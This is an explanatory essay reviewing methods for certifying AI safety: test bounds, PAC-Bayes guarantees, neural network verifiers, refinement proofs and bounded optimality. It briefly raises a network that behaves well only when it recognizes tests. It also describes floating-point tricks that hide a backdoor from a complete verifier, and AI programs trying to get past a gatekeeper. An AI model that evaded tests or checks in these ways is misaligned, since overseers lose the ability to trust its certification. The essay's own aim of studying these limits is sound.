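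The 3/n bound fails when deployment differs from testing. Suppose a network always fails in a situation that comes up once in a million test trials but once in a hundred uses in deployment. It has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 trials without a failure. The bound would then put its failure rate below 0.003%, but in deployment it would fail 1% of the time. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, engineers can multiply the bound by k. But an opponent who chooses the inputs can make k as large as they like, as the attackers did by steering KataGo into rare positions. A network that could recognize tests might also behave well only during them, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

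### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound uses the training data themselves as evidence, with a correction because the network was fitted to them. PAC-Bayes bounds base this correction on how much the network learned from the data. In a simple version, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

P is a distribution over possible networks, fixed before seeing the data, and Q is the distribution after training. R̂ is the average error on the n training examples, and R is the expected error on new examples from the same source. If Q is a single network with a b-bit description, P can give that network a probability of about 2^−b, which makes the KL term about 0.69b. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that a model with billions of parameters can therefore have a strong guarantee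 if it has low training error and compresses well.

Most networks do not compress nearly enough. Without compression, the bound for the previous section's million-weight network is vacuous unless there are at least about 11 million examples. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, with some randomness in its weights. Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to large language models in 2024, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). But their bound for LLaMA 2 applied to a version compressed to 2 bits per weight, and may not hold for the original.

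Newer work bounds only what fine-tuning adds to an existing model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. The base model adds nothing to the description because its developers fixed it beforehand. In the most compact case, 80 bits describe everything that an 8-billion-parameter judge learned from the new data. The formula above then gives a correction, at 95% confidence, of about 21 percentage points for 792 examples and 1.1 points for 300,567.

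On the larger dataset, Lamb and colleagues certify error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. These compact judges make 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more errors than judges trained with standard LoRA, for which the bound is vacuous. The certificate holds only if the base model's developers did not train on the same examples, which is hard to check for public datasets.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They first train a teacher without limiting its size, then distil what it learned into a very compact update to the same base model. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its guaranteed accuracy is within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. Without distillation, the guaranteed accuracy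 was 15% lower on average. Distillation can therefore make a network easier to certify, although it can also introduce errors.

If engineers can collect fresh test data, testing gives a stronger guarantee than PAC-Bayes. Suppose the 80-bit judge made no errors on its 300,567 training examples. The tighter formula that Lamb and colleagues use would bound its error rate at about 0.024%, while the same number of fresh trials without an error would bound it at 0.001%. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that engineers can use every labelled example for training. It offers no extra protection when deployment changes. Lamb and colleagues note that a new system prompt for the model being judged, or a different mix of user requests, requires a new certificate.

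### What an average hides

A judge with a certified error rate of 17% could miss every example of a danger that makes up one case in a thousand, because these misses would add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. Training can also make a model worse at handling rare dangers while its average performance improves. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a driving model that handles rare hazards much worse than another but has a lower average loss, because it predicts routine driving slightly better.

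One proposal is to give each requirement its own data and its own limit on loss, so that smoother driving cannot compensate for collisions. Engineers then test the system on new requirements as well as new examples. With losses between 0 and 1, each requirement's score is the square of the amount by which the system's average loss exceeds the limit. With the simplest method, engineers need about 351,000 new requirements and 70 million examples to estimate how much worse the average score is on new requirements than on the training ones, to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A more efficient method needs fewer examples. Neither method protects against a danger that the designers' entire family of requirements omits.

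### Formal verification of networks

Verification can cover every input in a region, including those too rare to appear in any sample. A verifier starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains each neuron's possible values. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives an output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons cannot both be active.

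Linear bound propagation fixes this by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. The first neuron is at most (x+1)/2 and the second at most (1−x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. When linear bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as x above and below zero, and bounds each one separately. Each neuron that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a difficult proof can take far too long.

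*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of these methods on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million, although the two transformers that classified images had fewer than 80,000. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Participants had voted on which benchmarks to include in that track, so the tool's 94% success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform on arbitrary networks. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the second-place tool over two months.

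The competition has grown since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. But verifiers also have bugs. The tool that finished fourth in 2026 gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, which the running network does not use.

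Most of the properties concerned small, well-defined sets of inputs. One group of networks uses five numbers describing the situation to advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and the verifier checks the advice over ranges of those numbers. Image classifiers have to give the same answer when each pixel changes by a small amount.

Lechner and colleagues prove safety over unlimited time for small control networks. They look for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the system can never leave. They train another network to define this set, and a solver looks for counterexamples, which become new training data. The proof requires an exact description of how the controlled system responds to each action.

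Nobody can write a comparable property for a language model, because no formula picks out the requests that could lead to harm or the answers that would be harmful. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next, and neither appears in the text. The number of possible prompts is not itself the obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, but a formula can describe even an infinite set, such as a range of real numbers.

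The competition's language benchmark shows how much designers have to leave out. They took sentences from two datasets, one about medical questions and one about users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and generated paraphrases of each sentence. A language model converted the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier checked that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the right label throughout the smallest box containing all these lists. The proof covers the classifier but not the model that produces the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

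### Predicting behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe without waiting for one to appear in a sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to watch the network during training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to improve an estimate based on the network's weights. Researchers would then train the network until the estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably small.

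The central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any type of network and any desired precision, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The estimator would not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has such an estimator for the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when the inputs follow a normal distribution. It calculates the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. For random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

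The essay illustrates the approach by estimating how far numbers with an even count of prime factors outnumber those with an odd count, as a share of all numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion. In a random sample of 1,000, one kind typically outnumbers the other by about 32, so sampling suggests a difference of about 3%. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's result gives no information about another's. It therefore doesn't extend the surplus of 32 to the unchecked numbers, and its estimate is about 32 in a billion. But even if every number actually had an even count, checking 1,000 of them would move this estimate by only about one in a million.

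The same assumption of independence could make an estimate of the chance of catastrophe useful or dangerously wrong. Suppose a network causes harm only when three internal conditions occur together, each with a chance of one in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, the chance of harm is one in a billion, and an estimator could calculate this without running billions of trials. But if training has linked them so that they always occur together, the true chance is one in a thousand, which is a million times higher.

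ARC argues that such a link must have a structural cause, which an estimator could take into account once someone identified it. ARC concedes in the essay that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. The structure might also be hidden in a finished network, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording the structure as training creates it.

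Another obstacle is that researchers know the distribution of users' requests only through examples. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the essay calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. So mechanistic estimation cannot yet certify any trained language model.

### Programs that no rulebook can certify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) also illustrates a general limit on certifying programs. In its example, a gatekeeper decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run, and a program is unsafe if it ever opens a certain safe. A program could run some other computation first and open the safe only if that computation finishes, so it is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. The gatekeeper can catch every unsafe program by running it for long enough, but no method can confirm that every safe program is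 safe, because the halting problem is undecidable.

A longer rulebook does not remove the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify, and this program is only about as long as the rulebook's checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook cannot allow one. The search never ends, and the safe stays closed. With a time limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can always find the answer by running the program for T steps. But a similar program can run the checker on itself and open the safe only if the checker certifies it as safe, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the time limit.

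A single pass through a fixed network always finishes, so these theorems do not rule out verifying it. They become relevant when a network writes programs, or acts for an unlimited time with memory that can keep growing.

The usual reply is that designers can choose systems that are easy to certify. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Operating systems already use this approach for eBPF programs, which extend the system's core. A verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof. Hard cases also seem rare among ordinary programs. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test caught every program known to be unsafe. That result gives little assurance if an AI system is trying to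 get past the checker, because its programs will not be random.

Pérez-Acle also recommends requirements that a program can visibly satisfy, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can confirm that the program published the statement first, but the program could still go on to open the safe.

Systems that are easy to certify may be less useful. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs easier. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one classifier correctly labeled about 84% of the original images, and a verifier proved that its label stayed correct under every permitted change for 66% of the images. For changes up to four times as large, the corresponding figures for a classifier of the same design were only 57% and 35%.

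## Can a proof about an abstract agent be carried down to running code?

The safety theorems treat an agent as a mathematical rule, and most verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function. But a machine runs code, which rounds almost every number it calculates and may contain bugs. Computer scientists have a method called refinement for carrying a proof about an abstract design down to the code that implements it.

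### Refinement

A specification describes what a system may do and often leaves several options open. A program refines the specification if the specification allows everything that an observer could see the program do. Suppose an agent's specification requires it to either stop or call its mentor when its estimated risk is above 1%. A program that always calls the mentor refines this specification, and so does one that always stops.

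The usual way to prove refinement is forward simulation. The prover chooses a relation between the program's states and the specification's states, such as "the number in this memory cell is the risk estimate, rounded up", and then proves two things:

1. Every starting state of the program corresponds to some starting state of the specification.
2. Whenever the program takes a step from a state that corresponds to an abstract state, the specification allows a move with the same visible result, and the two new states correspond again.

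By induction, every run of the program, however long, matches a run that the specification allows. If the specification rules out an event, the program never produces it. Refinement therefore preserves properties of the form "this never happens", such as the Golden Handcuffs guarantee that the agent never triggers a certain event before a mentor does. Proofs can also be chained, with one linking the specification to the source code and another linking the source code to machine code.

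Refinement can fail to preserve the probabilities that a regret bound depends on. Kosoy's agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior. If the specification requires only that the agent pick some hypothesis with positive weight, a program that always picks the same one is a valid refinement, but the regret bound no longer holds. To keep the bound, the prover has to match probability distributions between the program and the specification instead of single steps.

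Guarantees about timing can also be lost, because a step in a specification usually takes no time. If a program needs three seconds to decide to brake, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres before it decides. Guarantees about secrecy can be lost too, because a specification that lets a program send any number also lets it send the user's password encoded as a number.

### Value iteration on a real machine

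A numerical program rarely matches its specification exactly, so the relation between them needs a tolerance. Value iteration is a simple case in which the tolerance can be calculated. In a known environment with finitely many states, it finds the highest total discounted reward available from each state. It starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere and repeatedly sweeps through the states:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

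Here r is the reward and p the probability of each next state. If two estimates differ by at most e in every state before an exact sweep, they differ by at most γe afterwards, because averaging and maximizing cannot increase the difference and discounting multiplies it by γ. An exact sweep leaves the true values unchanged, so it multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

A machine adds a rounding error of at most δ per sweep, so the error after k+1 sweeps is at most γ times the previous error, plus δ. Starting from an error of e₀, this gives

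$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma^k e_0+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and each action leads to at most two possible states. Values can then reach 100, and each update takes five arithmetic operations per action. In 32-bit arithmetic, δ is at most about 0.000027, including the error from storing γ and the probabilities, so the second term is about 0.0027. After 1,050 sweeps, the first term is about as small, and the total error is below 0.006.

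Suppose a safety theorem requires the agent to call its mentor whenever its best plan is worth 20 or less. If the program uses a threshold of 20.01 instead, it makes every call the theorem requires and a few unnecessary ones, so the proof still applies, with a margin of 0.01.

The margin depends on the number format and the horizon. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives a final error of up to 22 out of a maximum of 100. In 32-bit arithmetic with γ at 0.9999, it gives an error of up to 32 out of 10,000, which is about 120 times the share at 0.99.

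The program's choice of action is less reliable than its values, because rounding can change which of two nearly equal actions ranks higher. A theorem that requires the exact optimal action therefore does not carry over to the program. A policy based on values with an error of e can lose up to 2γe/(1−γ) in total reward, which is about 0.5 out of 100 when e is 0.0027.

### Verified learning and control software

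The best-known refinement proof is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved in 2009 that the C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program and added a proof about information flow, which does not cover leaks through timing.

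Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the original proof for 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of code.

Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill applied similar methods to machine learning in 2017, when they built Certigrad. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the gradients Certigrad calculates for training are correct on average. Correct gradients don't guarantee that the trained network behaves well. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while the running system uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. A network trained with Certigrad performed about as well as one trained with a standard tool.

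CertRL, published by Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues in 2021, is a computer-checked proof that value iteration and a related method, policy iteration, converge to the best policy. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a finite environment with known probabilities. The rounding bound above would be an additional step in applying the theorem to a program.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems in which a computer controls continuous motion. Engineers cannot prove in advance that a real vehicle obeys a set of equations, so the KeYmaera X tools check whether it does while it is moving. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and its controller decides what to do every tenth of a second.

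If the car accelerates for one cycle, it covers 2.01 metres and needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.82 metres away. KeYmaera X can prove that a car following the general form of this rule never hits the obstacle.

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into runtime monitors, which are formulas that are true only when the model allows the latest step. One monitor checks each decision before it takes effect, and the car brakes if the check fails. Another checks whether the car's motion fits the equations.

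According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these formulas cannot run on a computer as written because they use exact real numbers. VeriPhy, the next tool in the line, replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. For example, if the distance is between 42.80 and 42.83 metres, the car brakes. VeriPhy then produces machine code through CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *HELIX* (2026) describes another verified method, which translates control software into the intermediate language of the widely used LLVM compilers.

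The safety proof makes no assumption about how the controller chooses, so the controller can be an unverified neural network, but it assumes that the sensors are accurate and the brakes work as modelled. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², a car that accelerated at 42.82 metres hits the obstacle at almost 13 m/s, even if the second monitor detects the weak braking at once.

Engineers can write such models for many machines. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists proofs made with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, for car control, aircraft collision avoidance and the European Train Control System.

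### When rounding breaks a proof about a network

Value iteration tolerates rounding because each sweep shrinks earlier errors. A network that classifies images has no such correction, and a tiny change in its scores can change the label. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked a "complete" verifier, which is designed to always determine whether small changes to an image can alter its label.

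Researchers darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted change would alter the network's label for it. They then had the verifier find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and made tiny random adjustments to the result. These adjustments changed the rounding errors, which sometimes switched the network to another label. Across 64 images and five standard ways of running the network, this refuted the verifier's claim in 82 of 320 cases. A fast algorithm for graphics processors, which had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

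The verifier's own arithmetic can also be wrong. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a neuron that adds a huge number ω, −ω and 1. In 64-bit arithmetic with ω = 2^54, ω − ω + 1 is 1, but ω + 1 − ω is 0, because rounding removes the 1. The network added the 1 last and got the right answer, but the verifier lost the 1 and wrongly concluded that no input could change the label.

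The verifier made this mistake with each of three solvers, for all 8,500 combinations of settings that Zombori and colleagues tried. They also show how to use such a network to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers the backdoor, and the verifier gives the same results as for the original network.

It is harder to get a false guarantee from a verifier that allows a safety margin. One such method calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is larger than Lε, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses this rule, calculates with exact fractions, and has a formal proof of correctness.

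For ordinary trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far smaller than the 0.14 to 0.3 that users normally ask about. But an attacker who controls the weights can add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect from the output. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, so the certifier's results do not change. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above a million are 1/16 apart, and rounding errors can be larger than the real signal. After this change, Murray found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified digit images, and for 7.9% of the certified images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

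Murray fixes this by requiring a gap larger than Lε + E, where E bounds the effect of rounding at the original image and at every image within ε of it. If the gap is 0.5, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, the image passes as long as E is below 0.05. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table gives the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the certifier can certify.

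| Test images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With E tightened by measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The new method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and large language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

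Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, which involves details that the mathematics leaves out, such as rounding. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x|+1), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, because the denominator rounds up. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and left the rest unsettled.

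Another difficulty is that different chips may add the same numbers in different orders. In slides, Continental (2026) announces two verifiers designed to cover this. Jia and Rinard suggest removing the problem by rounding. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact answer. The program then matches the mathematics, but engineers have to train the network under this restriction.

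### Machine-checked learning theory

The theorem about the abstract agent can also be wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published convergence proofs with serious errors. One main result was later withdrawn by its authors as wrong, and a proof in the first edition of a standard textbook had a gap. Zhang wrote a Lean proof for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without knowing the environment's probabilities. The proof shows that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 in a finite environment.

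Zhang began the project without knowing Lean and finished it in three months of part-time work, using AI models to explain the language and find existing results. The proof covers the version of Q-learning that people normally use, in which the learning rate falls on a fixed schedule. Older proofs often based the rate on a separate count of visits to each state-action pair, which makes the mathematics easier but is rare in practice.

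The result is still an asymptotic guarantee. The proof also covers a related algorithm that estimates values with a linear formula and whose update rule is defined over the real numbers. Lean therefore marks the rule as "noncomputable", meaning that it can be used in proofs but cannot be run.

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to current systems, language-model agents that learn by writing notes and reusable procedures for themselves while their weights stay fixed. Its Lean proof first bounds the regret of a reference algorithm that chooses among a growing library of procedures. It then adds a term to the bound for each way the real agent may differ from the reference, such as lacking a useful procedure in its library or executing one imperfectly.

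This works like the rounding bound for value iteration, except that nobody has measured the differences for a deployed agent. If execution errors add a loss of 0.05 per task, the bound on average regret never falls below 0.05. Li and colleagues prove that regret per task goes to zero if all the terms grow slowly enough, but their conditions must be assumed or proved for the agent.

### What cheap proofs change

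Zhang judged in November 2025 that AI models could not complete such a project alone. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

Proofs about software have also become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that these proofs are 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof.

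The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved them for 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs show that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

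This property is much weaker than seL4's, since a library could return a wrong answer without crashing. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That proof was possible because the standard already specified what zlib should do.

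Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust a compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers.

Kleppmann argues that proofs suit language models because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid step. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that this has happened. Its example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate the company's toolkit for building AI agents into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs but say it does not show that the toolkit is correct.

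A proof checker also accepts useless theorems. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, including "this agent is safe". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from the phrase "formally verified", because people use it to mean many different things.

Proofs that take little work to produce could cover most of the ordinary code around an AI system's weights. Engineers could prove that the program running the network never reads the wrong part of memory, whatever the prompt, and that its outputs stay within a stated distance of the exact mathematical result. They could also prove that every action passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that nothing can bypass the code for handing control to a mentor. The safe agents described earlier all depend on that handover.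 Each of these proofs would show that some specific failure never happens.

None of these proofs would constrain what the network has learned. A language model's program could run without crashing on every possible prompt and still give a user instructions for making a weapon. A monitor alone does not solve this problem, because it needs a formula for what to block. The car's formula follows from the laws of motion and a braking distance, but as the previous section explained, nobody knows how to write one for a conversation, and making proofs easier to produce would not provide it.

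## Should the target be the best program a real machine can run?

The approaches described so far start with an ideal agent and try to limit what an implementation loses. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), instead start with a given computer and ask which program would do best on it. They call such a program bounded-optimal and propose that AI researchers aim for it.

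They contrast it with two older standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No real program can do this in an interesting environment, because calculating the action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out which action would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

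A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where M is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program l. Slow thinking lowers V, because the world keeps changing while the program runs.

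### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives. If no network has finished reading by then, the letter goes into a reject bin.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick network takes one second and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. The machine uses the answer from the more accurate network that has finished. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0.

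| Program | Correct bin | Wrong bin | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Slow network only | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Quick network, then slow | 69% | 21% | 10% |

The bounded-optimal program runs the quick network and then the slow one. A network that took 12 seconds and was always right would be calculatively rational but would sort no letters.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 networks. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Even if the networks always run in order of quality, there are about a trillion possible sequences. Their algorithm finds the best one in about a million steps.

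They also prove a bound for networks learned from data. Suppose each learned network scores within 0.02 of the best possible network with the same running time, and the designers' estimate of each network's score is off by at most 0.01. Then the program they build scores within 0.04 of the bounded-optimal one. The proof does not require realizability, because it compares the learned networks with the best ones the machine can run and assumes nothing about how people write postcodes. But a mistake on one letter does not affect later letters, so this setting has no traps.

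### Optimal up to a constant factor

Finding the exact best program is usually hopeless for larger problems, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n)$$

V* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. So once problems are hard enough, the program running on kM does at least as well as the best program running on M. Computer scientists also ignore constant factors when they call a sorting algorithm optimal.

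The allowance lets the designers handle an unknown deadline by combining programs for known ones. They take the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and run them in that order. When the real deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer so far.

Suppose the deadline arrives after 33 seconds. The program designed for 64 seconds is at least as good as any designed for 33. Running every program up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 seconds, or just under 32 seconds on a machine four times as fast. Four times the speed is always enough, because the first program designed for at least the real deadline takes less than twice that deadline, and running the earlier programs at most doubles the total. If the separate programs are optimal only up to some factor, the required speedup is four times the largest such factor.

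The construction needs a signal that the deadline has arrived. In the sorting example, the arrival of the next letter is that signal. If the value of a result instead falls by a fixed amount with each second of delay, the designers must specify the quality at which the program stops. Russell and Subramanian do not address deadlines that pass without warning.

### AIXItl and the Gödel machine

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI. The agent considers every program up to l bits long and gives each one t computation steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs and takes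 the action with the highest estimate.

No program within the limits that has such a proof can give a higher estimate than AIXItl does. But each action takes about 2^l·t steps. If programs can be up to 100 bits long and each runs for a microsecond, one action would take about 4 × 10^16 years. The initial search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl may also pass over a program that acts well if nobody can prove a high enough estimate of its reward.

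In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) tries to avoid such enormous constants with a machine that can rewrite all of its own software. It starts with any ordinary program for choosing actions and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

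A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for whatever the search might find later, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. For example, a Gödel machine could start with AIXItl in a simple environment where pressing a lever gives the maximum reward. A short proof might show that it should abandon AIXItl's long initial search and start pressing the lever.

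The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. If it never finds a proof, it keeps its original program, however bad that is. It can change its utility function only if the change scores better under the old one, a rule that preserves bad utility functions as well as good ones. If an axiom about the environment is false, a valid proof could lead to a disastrous rewrite.

### Learning which predictions to trust

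Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, rely on track records instead of proofs. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and predicts the reward. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. They call the agent rational if, in the long run, it does not overestimate its rewards on average, and if it keeps testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent predicts. In those tests, the total amount by which rewards fall short of the hypothesis's promises must grow without limit.

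Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be infeasible. If no efficient program can predict such digits better than chance, the agent learns to value them at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

The theory also covers some worlds that contain the agent. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew everything its program would do, it would always prefer the option it was not going to choose, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the new criterion learns to choose the first option.

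Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with a simulated auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, but each gets a small regular allowance so that it can eventually afford another test. The agent's computing time exceeds that of its hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designers like.

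The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the wait depends heavily on the allowance scheme. In one suggested scheme, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose other hypotheses already bid 0.5 for a reliable option, and hypothesis 100 recommends a better one worth 0.7. Hypothesis 100 cannot afford to outbid them until about round 10^2171. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the theorem's conditions and shortens the wait to about six million rounds.

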